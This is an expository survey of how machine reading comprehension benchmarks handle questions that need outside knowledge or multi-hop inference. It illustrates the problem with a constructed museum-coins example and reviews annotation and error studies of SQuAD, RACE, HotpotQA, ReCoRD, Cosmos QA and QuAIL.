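# World Knowledge and Multi-Hop Inference in Machine Reading Comprehension

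## Why some answers cannot be copied from the passage

In machine reading comprehension, a program receives a text, called the passage, and must answer a question about it. Researchers use the task to measure how well a program understands language. Often the passage states the answer directly, but sometimes the reader has to add a fact that the writer left out. This background knowledge may be common sense (fish is not vegan) or encyclopedic (Dresden is in Saxony). Many questions that require it are also multi-hop questions, which means the reader must use two or more facts, called hops, to get from the question to the answer.

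A constructed example shows the difficulty. Suppose a museum guide contains these two sentences:

> The museum's third gallery holds coins struck under Suleiman the Magnificent. Its fourth gallery holds coins struck under Trajan.

Two questions go with the passage:

- Question A: Which gallery shows coins of an empire that still existed in 1900?
- Question B: What was the year of that empire's abolition?

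The answers are the third gallery and 1922. The hops that lead to them are as follows.

| Hop | Needed for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The third gallery holds coins struck under Suleiman | A and B | Stated |
| Suleiman ruled the Ottoman Empire | A and B | Unstated |
| The Ottoman Empire still existed in 1900 | A and B | Unstated |
| Turkey's Grand National Assembly abolished the Ottoman sultanate in 1922, which ended the empire | B | Unstated |

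The Ottoman Empire is the bridge entity, which links one hop to the next. Neither the passage nor the questions mention it, but a reader needs it to connect Suleiman to a date.

A reader can answer Question A without ever having heard of Suleiman. If they know that Trajan was a Roman emperor and that Rome's empire had fallen long before 1900, they can rule out the fourth gallery and pick the only one left. Researchers call this a shortcut, a way to get the right answer without making the inference that the question's author meant to test.

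### How an extractive reader picks its answer

For several years most programs built for this task were extractive readers, which answer only by selecting a span, a continuous stretch of words in the passage. The format owes much to *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a dataset for which crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlighted each answer in the text. Every answer in its 107,785 question-answer pairs is therefore a span. One attraction of this rule was that spans are easier to grade than free-form answers.

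An extractive reader works in three steps. A neural network first turns every word of the question and the passage into a list of numbers that reflects the word in its context. From these numbers the reader computes two scores for each word, one for how well it would serve as the start of the answer and one for how well it would serve as the end. It converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the start probabilities add up to one and so do the end probabilities. Finally it returns the span from word *i* to word *j* with the highest value of

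P_start(*i*) × P_end(*j*), where *i* ≤ *j*.

*A Simple and Effective Model for Answering Multi-span Questions* (2019) describes the standard design as choosing the start position *i* and end position *j* whose probabilities have the highest product, with *i* ≤ *j* so that the answer cannot end before it begins. Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, also required *j* to be at most 15 words after *i*. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, added the raw start and end scores instead of multiplying probabilities. This selects the same span because the logarithm of the product is the sum of the two scores minus a constant.

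The museum passage has 19 words, so it has 19 × 20 / 2 = 190 possible spans. In an example with invented numbers for Question A, the reader gives "third" a start probability of 0.40 and "fourth" 0.35, and gives the first "gallery" an end probability of 0.40 and the second "gallery" 0.45. "Third gallery" then scores 0.160 and "fourth gallery" 0.158, but the twelve-word span from "third" to the second "gallery" scores highest, at 0.180. This can happen because the formula scores the start and end separately, so a reader without evidence favoring either gallery may take the start from one and the end from the other.

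In many reading tests, a model can locate the answer by finding words that the question shares with the relevant part of the passage. One SQuAD question asks how many provinces the Ottoman Empire contained in the 17th century, and the paragraph reads "At the beginning of the 17th century the empire contained 32 provinces". Almost every content word in the question appears within a few words of the answer. Chen and colleagues measured how much their model relied on such overlap. One set of inputs marked passage words that also appeared in the question, and another linked similar words, such as "car" and "vehicle". Removing either set alone lowered the model's F1 score on SQuAD (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) from 78.8 to 77.3, while removing both lowered it to 59.4.

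Question A offers no such help, because the words it shares with the passage, "gallery" and "coins", each occur once in every sentence. The words that determine the answer, "empire", "existed" and "1900", do not appear in the passage. Still, the right answer is among the 190 spans. If the network has learned some association between Suleiman and a state that lasted into the 20th century, that association can raise the score of "third", and the reader can answer correctly. Finding out how often extractive readers failed on questions of this type requires counting their errors.

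The model cannot answer question B correctly, because the formula scores only the passage's 190 spans and none of them is "1922". Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia before adapting it to answer questions, so its weights, the numbers that a network adjusts in training, may encode the date of the empire's end. Even then, the output layer could only select a span from the passage.

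Today's language models write their answers word by word, so they can produce "1922" whether or not it occurs in the passage. Their difficulty is in finding the right fact in memory and connecting it to the right part of the text.

### Three uses of background knowledge

Background knowledge can enter a reading question at three different places, and a test that lumps them together is hard to interpret.

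In the mildest case, world knowledge is needed only to match the question's wording to the passage's. Rajpurkar and colleagues give the question "Which governing bodies have veto power?" The passage mentions the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union and their powers of amendment and veto. A reader has to know that these two institutions are governing bodies, but the rest of the sentence matches the question so closely that a program with no information about the Council will probably still select the right words.

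Question A requires outside knowledge to choose between two candidates, because the passage mentions two galleries in identical contexts. *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive* (Gardner, Berant and colleagues, 2019) describes span extraction as in effect a multiple-choice test with about a hundred options, or many fewer if the system can tell which spans are likely candidates. Here the words "which gallery" reduce the options to two, so a system that guesses between them will be right half the time.

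The answer to Question B has to come from world knowledge, and guessing is of little use because any year in history is a possible answer. Question B also depends on the choice made in Question A, so a wrong answer can indicate which step failed. A model that answers 476, a common date for the fall of the Western Roman Empire, has probably followed the wrong ruler. One that answers 1923, the year the Turkish republic was founded, has probably found the right empire but got the date wrong.

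Researchers disagree about whether Question B belongs in a reading test. Gardner and colleagues think it does not. Their example is "What is the population of the country Trump visited?", asked about a passage that names the country but not its population. They concede that answering takes some understanding of the passage, but they consider it undesirable that it also takes a specific fact unrelated to the passage. They do not reject background knowledge altogether, since they also call understanding a text in terms of what one already knows a key aspect of reading. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, give background knowledge a larger role. They adopt a definition of comprehension as building a model of the situation that best explains both the text and the reader's background knowledge.

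The same paper cites a standard from Burges (2013), under which a machine comprehends a passage if it can answer any question about it that a majority of native speakers could answer correctly. Question B probably would not count as a fair question under this standard, since most people do not have the year 1922 memorized. That is a reasonable objection to using the question to measure reading alone. The objection has less force when the aim is to test whether a model can combine evidence from the passage with facts it has memorized, because such a question has to require an outside fact. The tester then needs to check separately that the model knows that fact.

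### Stated, remembered and missing facts

Multi-hop questions do not always require memory. If the museum guide also included the sentence "Suleiman ruled the Ottoman Empire, which lasted until 1922", the text would contain every fact needed for Question B. The model would still have to connect the gallery to the ruler and the ruler to the date, but it could copy the answer. Every hop would use in-context facts, meaning facts stated in the text that the model receives with the question.

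In the original version, the reader must combine an in-context fact (the ruler's name next to the gallery) with parametric knowledge (facts a model learned in training and stores in its weights). The two versions have the same answer and nearly the same chain of inference, but success on one does not guarantee success on the other. Experimenters can use this by controlling where each fact is stored.

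In a closed-book test, the model gets the question without the passage. Question B makes no sense in that form because "that empire" has nothing to refer to, but a tester could ask when the Ottoman Empire ended to check whether the model has stored the date. If the guide gave 1950 as the end of the empire, there would be a knowledge conflict, in which the passage contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. A model may also use chain of thought, which means writing out its reasoning before it answers. For example, it could first write that Suleiman was an Ottoman sultan. This puts the bridge entity in the text, where the model can use it like any other word. Without chain of thought, the inference has to happen inside the network.

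Other questions are ones that nobody could answer. "On which day of the week did the museum buy its Trajan coins?" is about the passage, but if no record of the purchase survives, neither close reading nor general knowledge will help, so the correct response is to decline to answer.

The best-known collection of unanswerable questions, SQuAD 2.0, mixes this sort with others. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) created it in *Know What You Don't Know* by adding 53,775 questions to SQuAD. They asked crowdworkers for questions that referred to things in the paragraph and could not be answered from it alone, but for which it contained a plausible wrong answer. Some of these questions have no answer at all. One is after which battle Union forces left Jacksonville for good during the American Civil War. There was no such battle, because they retreated to the city and held it for the rest of the war,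 as the paragraph describes.

But the questions that can't be answered "from the paragraph alone" include some that a well-read person could answer at once. Another paragraph reports a 2011 finding that a variant of the bacterium *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death, and the question is "Who discovered *Y. pestis*?" The answer is Alexandre Yersin, in 1894. A third item pairs a sentence about sea-level projections in a climate panel's Third Assessment Report with a question about the fourth, which also exists and contains its own projections. Under the rules of SQuAD 2.0, Question B is unanswerable for the same reason. A model would score zero for answering "1922" and get full marks for declining to answer.

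Devlin and colleagues enabled BERT to return no answer by treating "no answer" as one more span, located at a special marker in front of the text. The program returns a real span only if its score beats the marker's by a margin that the developers choose to maximise F1 on a set of practice questions. For Question B, returning no answer is the best that an extractive reader can do. Such readers are prone to giving a wrong answer when the passage contains something of the right type. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that when systems wrongly answered an unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible wrong answer that the crowdworker had marked. If the museum guide mentioned that the third gallery opened in 1987, a reader looking for a year could wrongly return that one.

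SQuAD 2.0 rewards a model for relying only on the passage. This is useful for a program that must not go beyond its documents, but the dataset does little to test whether a model can supply a missing fact when a question requires one.

### The same distinction in human readers

Long before anyone built extractive readers, psychologists who study reading distinguished text-connecting inferences, which join parts of a text, from gap-filling inferences, which use prior knowledge to add what the text leaves out. In *Reading comprehension and vocabulary*, Cain and Oakhill (2014) tested both in 83 children aged 10 and 11. For a text-connecting question, the children read that Mum looked for the cleaning equipment and found the bucket in the cupboard under the stairs, and then had to say where she had looked. For a gap-filling question, they read about a small creature that ignored Jake's crumbs,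 hopped into the water and swam away, and had to say what sort of animal it was. The natural answer is a frog, but that word does not appear in the passage, so an extractive reader could do no better than "a small creature".

The children got 57% of the text-connecting questions right and 48% of the gap-filling ones. With only six questions of each type, this difference is weak evidence, but *Online inference making and comprehension monitoring in children during reading* reports the same tendency across several earlier studies. *Inferential Processing in Autistic and Non-Autistic Readers* (Howard, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which autistic readers often differ from non-autistic readers in how quickly or accurately they draw inferences that need world knowledge, while the two groups tend to perform alike on inferences closer to the text. This suggests that the two abilities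 can vary independently.

The two types overlap. To connect the cleaning equipment with the bucket, a child has to know that people clean with buckets, so even a text-connecting inference can need some outside knowledge, of the same sort that SQuAD's "governing bodies" needs. Ma, Flor and Wang (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Inference Making Questions for Reading Comprehension Assessments*, found that trained people can apply the categories fairly consistently. Two of them, working independently, assigned the same type to 86% of the 192 questions in a school reading test. When asked to write questions for a particular type of inference, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced good-quality questions 93.8% of the time, but only 42.6% of them called for the type requested. Designers of benchmarks for machines run into the same problem, because a question that looks as if it needs outside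 knowledge may not need any.

Oakhill and Cain (2018), in *Children's Problems With Inference Making*, describe an experiment by Cain and colleagues (2001) on children who read words normally for their age but understand texts poorly. The experimenters taught all the children facts about an imaginary planet until every child knew them perfectly, then gave them stories that required those facts. The poor comprehenders still did worse on the inference questions. They knew the facts but failed to use them. (Other work that Oakhill and Cain cite puts more weight on how readily available the knowledge is.) Similarly, a language model may give the right year when asked directly about the Ottoman Empire and still miss Question B. Only a test that checks both the knowledge and the inference can distinguish this failure from ignorance of the fact.

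### Scoring short answers

Most of the benchmarks in this field grade short answers with two scores, which Rajpurkar and colleagues defined for SQuAD. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is 1 if the answer is identical to the reference answer and 0 if it is not. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It treats each answer as an unordered bag of words and combines precision (*P*), the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, with recall (*R*), the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer:

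F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If there are several reference answers, the one that gives the highest score counts. The benchmark's overall result is the average over all questions. For the museum, with "third gallery" and "1922" as the references, the scores come out like this:

| Question | Answer given | Correct? | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the third gallery | Yes | 1 | 1.00 |
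| A | third | Yes | 0 | 0.67 |
| A | fourth gallery | No | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 1922 | Yes | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 November 1922 | Yes | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | The Ottoman Empire ended in 1922 | Yes | 0 | 0.33 |
| B | 1923 | No | 0 | 0.00 |

The wrong answer "Fourth gallery" earns half a point because one of its two words is in the reference. The full sentence about the Ottoman Empire is correct but earns a third of a point, because four of its five remaining words are not in the reference. Exact match gives neither answer any credit.

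People lose points in the same way. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answers against those of others, exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%. The mismatches were mostly due to one person including a phrase that another left out, such as "movement of the monsoon trough" for "monsoon trough". Extra reference answers reduce the problem but do not remove it, and it is worse for models that answer in whole sentences. On questions like A, the scores can instead be too high. A program that picked a gallery by tossing a coin would average 50% on exact match and 75% on F1.

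## What annotated questions and errors show

The museum questions are constructed, and real test questions may seldom work like them. To find out how often a question depends on a fact missing from the passage, researchers have labelled what each item required in samples of questions or of models' wrong answers. Most of this work appeared between 2016 and 2022, so the error rates don't show what a 2026 model can do. The labels on questions remain more useful, because what a question requires doesn't change with the model.

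### How many questions need outside knowledge

Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 SQuAD questions, four from each of 48 articles. A question could receive more than one of five labels. In 64.1% of cases the question's sentence structure differed from the passage's, 33.3% of the questions used a synonym, 13.6% drew on several sentences and 6.1% were ambiguous. The fifth label, world knowledge, applied to 9.1%, and their example is the question about governing bodies with veto power. No label specifically identifies questions like Question A, in which an outside fact decides between two candidates. SQuAD cannot contain questions like Question B, because every SQuAD answer is a span.

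School exam questions might demand more, since their writers do not have to take the answer from the text. For *RACE*, Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) collected 97,687 multiple-choice questions from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18. Two crowdworkers answered and labeled each of 500 of the questions. Of these, 35.0% matched a stretch of the passage or paraphrased a single sentence, 33.4% required reasoning over one sentence, 25.8% required reasoning over several, and 5.8% had no unique answer in the passage. The paper also reprints another team's labels for 1,000 SQuAD questions, which put 74.1% in the two easiest classes, matching and paraphrase.

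Lai and colleagues do not make world knowledge one of these classes, but list it, without a percentage, among the common kinds of reasoning question. They note that most questions of this kind involve simple arithmetic. In their example, a park is open from 8 am to 5 pm, and the student must choose whether that makes eight, nine, ten or eleven hours a day. To get nine, a reader has to know that the hours run up to 12 and then start again, which gives four hours before noon and five after. The passage does not state this, but anyone who can tell the time knows it, which makes it a different sort of knowledge from knowing which empire Suleiman ruled.

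In *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*, Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020) annotated 50 questions from each of six datasets. Among many other features, they marked whether a question needed factual knowledge, which can be written down as a set of facts, or intuitive knowledge, which is hard to write down that way. The counts below exclude questions they judged unanswerable.

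| Dataset | Questions | Any outside knowledge | Factual | Intuitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (search-engine queries) | 30 | 3 (10%) | 0 | 3 |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 38 | 6 (16%) | 1 | 5 |
| HotpotQA (linked Wikipedia articles) | 50 | 8 (16%) | 3 | 5 |
| MultiRC (news, stories, textbooks) | 50 | 11 (22%) | 3 | 8 |
| ReCoRD (news, with a blank to fill) | 50 | 19 (38%) | 12 | 9 |
| DROP (football reports and history) | 50 | 20 (40%) | 6 | 14 |

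Of the 268 questions, 67 (25%) need some outside knowledge, but only 25 (9%) need factual knowledge. One factual question, from DROP, asks which position scored the shortest touchdown of an American football game. In the passage, "RB Cecil Sapp" scores from four yards, so the reader must know that RB (running back) is a position. A question that needs intuitive knowledge asks why Alexander the Great would have to declare an heir on his deathbed. The expected answer is that people would then know whom to follow.

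HotpotQA's figure is low even though its designers built it to test multi-hop reasoning. Schlegel and colleagues found that 23 of its 50 questions require the reader to join separate pieces of text through something that both mention. But the passages usually state all the facts, so a question can take several hops without requiring outside knowledge. In ReCoRD, a reader could answer 17 of the 50 questions only by ruling out every other option, as someone who has never heard of Suleiman can do with Question A.

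The samples are small, so the shares are rough estimates. For example, DROP's 20 out of 50 has a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 55%.

### Labelling wrong answers

Many questions in a dataset may need outside knowledge, but they may not be the ones that models get wrong. In *Comparative Analysis of Neural QA models on SQuAD*, Wadhwa, Chandu and Nyberg (2018) studied errors by running extractive readers on SQuAD's 10,570 development questions and sampling 100 wrong answers from each model. They sorted the errors into eight categories. Three concern the edges of the answer span, which may be too long, too short, or correct except for a detail such as a unit. The other five concern inference: evidence spread over several sentences, questions that paraphrase the passage, confusion between two things of the same type, questions that require world knowledge, and other missing inferences.

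The discussion of the results focuses on span boundaries, paraphrases and missing inferences rather than world knowledge. Paraphrases account for almost 15% of errors by one reader, BiDAF, and miscellaneous missing inferences account for almost 20% of errors by another, R-Net.

The example for world knowledge comes from an article on civil disobedience. The passage mentions disobedience against "non-governmental agencies such as trade unions, banks, and private universities". The question is "What public entity of learning is often target of civil disobedience?" The model answered "governmental".

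To answer correctly, a reader needs little outside knowledge beyond what a university is. Of the three kinds of organisation that the passage names, only universities have learning as their main purpose, unlike banks and trade unions, so "entity of learning" must mean the universities. The reader must also overlook the word "public" in the question, since the passage calls these universities private. This flaw in the question may explain the model's error. "Public" often means "run by the government", and a model that had learned this association could favor "governmental", even though the word occurs in the quoted text only as part of "non-governmental" and does not name anything. If so, the error came from applying outside knowledge that did not fit the question.

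Other labels would fit this error just as well. "Entity of learning" paraphrases "university", and the passage lists several organisations that a model could confuse. Wadhwa and colleagues say a question requires world knowledge if it cannot be answered from the passage alone, but this passage contains the answer.

The reverse happens with another of their examples, "Name a luxury division of Toyota." The passage lists Honda, Toyota and Nissan and then gives their luxury divisions as Acura, Lexus and Infiniti, "respectively". The model returned all three divisions. Wadhwa and colleagues classify this error as confusion between things of the same type, because a careful reader can find the answer by matching the two lists. But many people would instead remember that Lexus belongs to Toyota.

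Some annotators may not look for missing knowledge at all. In *Bend but Don't Break?*, Pugaliya, Route and colleagues (2019) sampled 100 completely wrong answers from each of four models on SQuAD, and none of their 13 error types is a lack of outside knowledge. Depending on the model, 24% to 39% of the errors were answers of the right type that named the wrong item. For example, when asked which team lost Super Bowl XXXIII, a model answered Denver instead of the Atlanta Falcons. Another 3% to 11% were correct answers that didn't match the reference answer.

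### A simpler explanation of the errors

People who label an error tend to name the skill they would have needed themselves. *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset* (Rondeau and Hazen, 2018) raised this objection and added that the same difficulty may be just as common among questions that models get right, which reading only the errors would not reveal.

Rondeau and Hazen compared successes with failures, using six sets of answers from single and combined versions of three reading models. All six matched a human answer exactly on 5,874 questions (55.6% of SQuAD's development set), and none was even partly right on 429 (4.1%). They then looked for features that a computer could measure and that separated the easy questions from the others.

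They judged each feature by its AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that the feature ranks a random easy question above a random question from the other group. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The reading difficulty of the text scored 0.53. The number of question words within ten words of the correct answer scored 0.60, or 0.70 when they compared the easy questions with the 429 hardest. The share of easy questions also varied with the type of answer. It was 83% when the answer was a date and 44% when the answer was not a name, number or other entity that standard software recognises.

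From this they inferred that the readers behaved roughly as if they followed four steps:

1. Work out from the question what type of answer it wants.
2. Find all the spans of that type in the passage.
3. Rank them by how many question words are nearby and how close they are.
4. Return the top one.

One SQuAD question asks when the Super Bowl will go back to using Roman numerals. The answer is "Super Bowl LI", but all the systems chose June 4, 2014, the only date in the passage.

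The answer to Question A must be a gallery, so the candidates are "third gallery" and "fourth gallery". Excluding the candidate's own words, the shared words "gallery" and "coins" occur twice within ten words of "third gallery" and three times within ten words of "fourth gallery", because "fourth gallery" has question words on both sides. The strategy therefore returns "fourth gallery", which is wrong. With a window of five words, the two galleries tie. Which empire Suleiman or Trajan ruled does not affect either result.

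Rondeau and Hazen doubt that the models follow these steps literally, and their best combination of features reached an AUC of only 0.71, which leaves much unexplained. They also excluded outside knowledge from the analysis because they wanted only features that a program could extract automatically, so missing knowledge may still have caused some of the errors. But their result weakens the case for inferring the cause of an error from its label. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled only failures, so their sample cannot show that a need for world knowledge makes a model fail. Showing that would also require knowing how often the model succeeds on questions with the same label.

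### Questions written to defeat a model

Rondeau and Hazen attribute this strategy's success to how people wrote the questions. Crowdworkers who can see a paragraph often turn one of its sentences into a question, so the question's words appear right beside the answer in the text.

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had workers write questions that a model would fail to answer correctly. A worker wrote a question about a SQuAD passage and marked the answer, and the model then tried to answer it. If the model's answer scored above 40% F1 against the worker's, the worker had to try again. The instructions advised against reusing words from the passage. Bartolo and colleagues collected 12,000 questions against each of three increasingly strong models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, whose F1 scores on SQuAD were 77.5, 90.3 and 93.6.

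They then labelled 100 questions from each set and 100 from SQuAD, giving each question up to three of 13 labels. The passage stated the answer in nearly the words of the question for 57% of the SQuAD questions, compared with 8% of the questions that had beaten BiDAF. Multi-hop questions and questions that needed external knowledge were more common in these sets than in SQuAD, and both became more common as the model in the loop grew stronger.

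Their example of external knowledge is "Which musician was featured in the film Stormy Monday?" The passage names the director, Mike Figgis, and then a cast of Tommy Lee Jones, Melanie Griffith, Sting and Sean Bean. To answer, a reader has to know that Sting is a musician. As in Question A, the reader needs an outside fact to choose among several candidates of the same type. Looking for the name nearest the question's words doesn't help, because the name closest to the film's title is the director's.

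The trend shows what people resorted to once easier tricks stopped working, and those tricks differed by model. Comparison questions, such as which of two people took office earlier, made up 11% of the sampled questions that beat BiDAF, 1% of those that beat BERT, and 3% of those that beat RoBERTa. Chance also played a part. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data from a different random initialization, it gave exactly the right answer to 19.7% of the development questions that had beaten the original.

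A further experiment suggests that the stronger models did not always fail for lack of facts. On test questions that RoBERTa had answered incorrectly, a RoBERTa model trained on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions scored 22.1 F1, while one trained on 10,000 questions that the much weaker BiDAF had answered incorrectly scored 39.9. The training questions came from different passages than the test questions, so they could have taught the model few of the facts the test required. They more likely taught it to handle indirect questions, perhaps including how to use facts already stored in its weights.

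### Whose knowledge counts as common

All these shares depend on where annotators draw the line between outside knowledge and ordinary understanding. Lai and colleagues, for example, call the park question world knowledge, but the scheme of Bartolo and colleagues has separate labels for numeric reasoning and external knowledge, and an annotator using it might well choose the numeric one. Comparing the percentages of two studies requires first checking how each would treat such a question.

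In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022), Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues tried to define in advance what outside knowledge a question could require. Their instructions let crowdworkers, who wrote 4,340 multiple-choice questions, assume general background knowledge but not specialised knowledge. The example was a sentence saying that Marilyn Monroe, as a model, straightened her curly brunette hair and dyed it blonde. Writers could assume readers know this means the hair on her head, not her arms. They could also ask what type of hair she was born with, because readers can infer that it was curly. They could not ask about her trademark red lipstick, because the passage does not mention it.

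The lipstick is an odd example of specialised knowledge, because the instructions call it her trademark and many people could picture it. The examples seem to separate knowledge of how things generally work from facts about a particular person, much as Schlegel and colleagues separate intuitive from factual knowledge. If that is the distinction, Question A breaks the rule, however famous Suleiman may be. If the rule instead depends on how many people know a fact, the verdict would vary with who was answering. Adults in Turkey presumably know which empire Suleiman ruled, but fewer people do in many other places.

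A rule against using obscure facts also affects what a later annotation can find. Sugawara and colleagues labelled 980 of their questions with seven types of comprehension, none of which is outside knowledge. Half of these questions came from workers who were trying to beat a model. The questions on which people outscored models by the widest margins more often involved numbers, space and time, or logic. Workers trying to beat a model therefore do not always turn to obscure facts, although in this case the rules told them not to.

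Unlike most of these studies, Schlegel and colleagues reported how well two annotators agreed. A second annotator labelled 20% of their sample, and the F1 overlap with the first annotator's labels was 0.82, ranging from 0.73 on ReCoRD to 0.88 on HotpotQA. This is respectable for such a detailed scheme, but the figure pools all the labels, so agreement on the need for knowledge could be higher or lower. Both annotators also helped design the framework, and people new to it might agree less.

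Even perfect agreement would show only what a question seems to need, not what a model used to answer it. Schlegel and colleagues give a ReCoRD item as an example of legal knowledge. Its blank stands for "the 1972 law that increased opportunities for women" in school and college sport, and the relevant line of the passage reads "Title IX helped open opportunity to women too". A person may recognise Title IX as that law, but a program could fill the blank without having learned that Title IX is a law, by noticing that "women" and some form of "opportunity" occur in both sentences. Conversely, a model that has stored the link between Toyota and Lexus can answer the Toyota question correctly without working out what "respectively" refers to. To tell how a model reached its answer, an experimenter has to change the passage or the question and see whether the answer changes.

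## Benchmarks written so that the passage is not enough

When annotators sampled questions from SQuAD and similar datasets, only a minority needed an outside fact, so researchers began building datasets in which most questions need one. These researchers had to keep question writers from simply rephrasing the passage and find a way to grade answers that do not appear in it. Requiring more hops, as HotpotQA does, solves neither problem.

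Between 2018 and 2021, benchmark designers tried three sources for the fact missing from the passage. Some expected the model to have learned it in training, some put it in a second text, and some required the model to look it up.

### Facts the model has to remember

*ReCoRD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) took its questions from news articles instead of having people write them. It split each of 170,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles in two. The opening paragraphs, which summarise the event, and the editors' bullet points became the passage. A program searched the rest of the article for sentences that shared no run of three words with the passage and whose names all occurred in it. It then blanked out one name, and the reader has to fill the gap with a name from the passage. Because the journalist wrote the sentence to add a detail or a consequence, the passage usually does not contain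 that information.

This produced 770,000 questions, many of them easy. Zhang and colleagues removed the 68% that an extractive reader called SAN answered correctly, gave the rest to crowdworkers, and dropped any they got wrong. Two workers had to answer a question correctly for it to enter the development or test set. The finished dataset has 120,730 questions.

One passage reports a lawsuit over the Led Zeppelin song "Stairway to Heaven". The sentence to complete says that parts of the song sound almost identical to significant portions of X, and the answer is "Taurus". The hops are:

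1. The suit alleges that the band took "Stairway to Heaven" from "Taurus" (stated).
2. If one song is taken from another, parts of the two probably sound alike (unstated).

A reader can also fill the gap without the second hop, because X has to be a song and "Taurus" is the only other song in the passage.

On the test set, people scored 91.69 F1, the best model (an extractive reader called DocQA) scored 46.65, and picking a name at random scored 19.12. The filtering widened the gap between people and models. Zhang and colleagues had removed the questions that one reading model could answer, and that model shared components with the others they tested. They had also removed the questions that people got wrong. Before that step, workers answered only about half correctly.

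Zhang and colleagues judged that 75 of 100 sampled questions required common sense, about twice the share that Schlegel and colleagues found to need outside knowledge. The two teams probably differed on which inferences to count. Zhang and colleagues include, for example, the inference that a man who steals a Porsche may go to jail, which another annotator could easily treat as ordinary understanding.

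*Cosmos QA* (Huang, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) takes its passages from blog posts about everyday life. Crowdworkers read a short passage and wrote questions about what it did not state, such as the likely cause or effect of an event, or what would have happened if things had gone differently. They also wrote the answer options, and the researchers recommended using few words from the passage in the correct option and as many as possible in the wrong ones, so that a model matching words would choose a wrong answer.

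In one passage, a blogger describes how humbling it is to need someone else's help with getting dressed, tying shoes and putting up hair. The question is why the writer might need this help, and the answer is a physical disability. A reader gets there in three hops:

1. The writer cannot get dressed alone (stated).
2. The writer is an adult (unstated, though a small child would not find this humbling).
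3. Adults who cannot dress themselves usually have an illness or a disability (unstated).

The wrong options are that the writer dislikes putting effort into these tasks and that the writer is bad at doing hair. The fourth option is "None of the above". The words "effort" and "hair" occur in the passage, but "physical" and "disability" do not.

Other workers then checked whether each question needed both the passage and common sense. If they found a question too easy to answer without one or the other, Huang and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the above". They did this for 2,369 of the 35,588 questions. In a sample of 500 answerable questions, 93.8% required common sense.

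People got 94.0% right and the best model, a version of BERT, got 68.4%. The human figure is a majority vote of three workers on 200 questions, which will tend to be higher than the score of one worker alone. Huang and colleagues also trained BERT with parts of the input missing:

| What BERT received | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage, question and options | 67.1% |
| Passage and options | 64.5% |
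| Question and options | 55.9% |
| Options only | 40.3% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The question adds little because many questions only ask what happened next or why, and a model can infer what is being asked from the options. BERT lost only 11 points when it could not see the passage, which is more worrying for a reading test.

If every question in a dataset needs outside knowledge, the dataset also can't test whether a model recognises when the passage is enough. *Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering* (Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2020) aims to fix this with QuAIL, a dataset that combines questions answerable from the text alone, questions that need world knowledge, and questions with no answer. It contains about 15,000 questions on 800 texts, divided equally between fiction, news, blogs and personal stories from Quora. Rogers and colleagues chose little-known fiction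 and personal stories partly because the events in them are unlikely to appear in a model's training data.

Crowdworkers wrote questions of nine prescribed types. Five types require world knowledge and ask about causes, characters' qualities, characters' beliefs, what happens next, and how long an event lasts. For most of the texts, a program checked that each question contained words typical of its type, such as "before" or "after" for questions about the order of events. Every question has four answer options, including "not enough information".

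In one story, hunters kill a beast in a forest at night. One of them, Ranur, says that it bit him, and his companion Char immediately shoots him through the heart. One question is what is probably true about the beast's bite, and the answer is that it is extremely dangerous. To infer this from the story, the reader has to know that people do not kill a companion over a harmless wound. Another question is what happened to Ranur's body. Someone who knows werewolf stories may favour the option that the others burned it, but the official answer is "not enough information".

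BERT scored highest on QuAIL, with 55.9%. There is no human accuracy to compare this with, because Rogers and colleagues measured how closely two volunteers agreed with the question writers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With all the questions mixed together, alpha was 0.60 overall and only 0.25 on the unanswerable ones. When the volunteers saw no world-knowledge questions, alpha on the unanswerable ones rose to 0.83. Rogers and colleagues concluded that in the mixed test the volunteers had treated world-knowledge questions as unanswerable because they did not want to guess. A model's score on QuAIL may therefore depend on how readily it guesses as well as on its knowledge.

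Among the question types listed above, BERT did well on how long events last (63.8% accuracy), although people agreed least on that type even with unanswerable questions excluded (0.37). One possible reason is that workers rarely wrote unanswerable questions about duration, so a model could learn to ignore the answer "not enough information" for those questions. When a linguist reworded 556 questions about the fiction texts, BERT's accuracy fell by 17 points to 36%, while human agreement stayed about the same.

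### A principle in one text and a case in another

A test can supply some of the background knowledge that its questions require. In *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018) modelled their dataset, OpenBookQA, on open-book exams. The "book" is a list of 1,326 elementary science facts. A crowdworker saw one of these facts, thought of a common fact that could be combined with it to give a new true statement, and turned that statement into a question with four options. Because the worker added the second fact, the question was not just a paraphrase of the book.

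The worker then tried the question on two simple programs, one based on text search and the other on word associations, and revised it until both failed. Finally, five other workers answered it, and it stayed in the dataset if at least four were right. Of 8,140 questions, 5,957 were kept.

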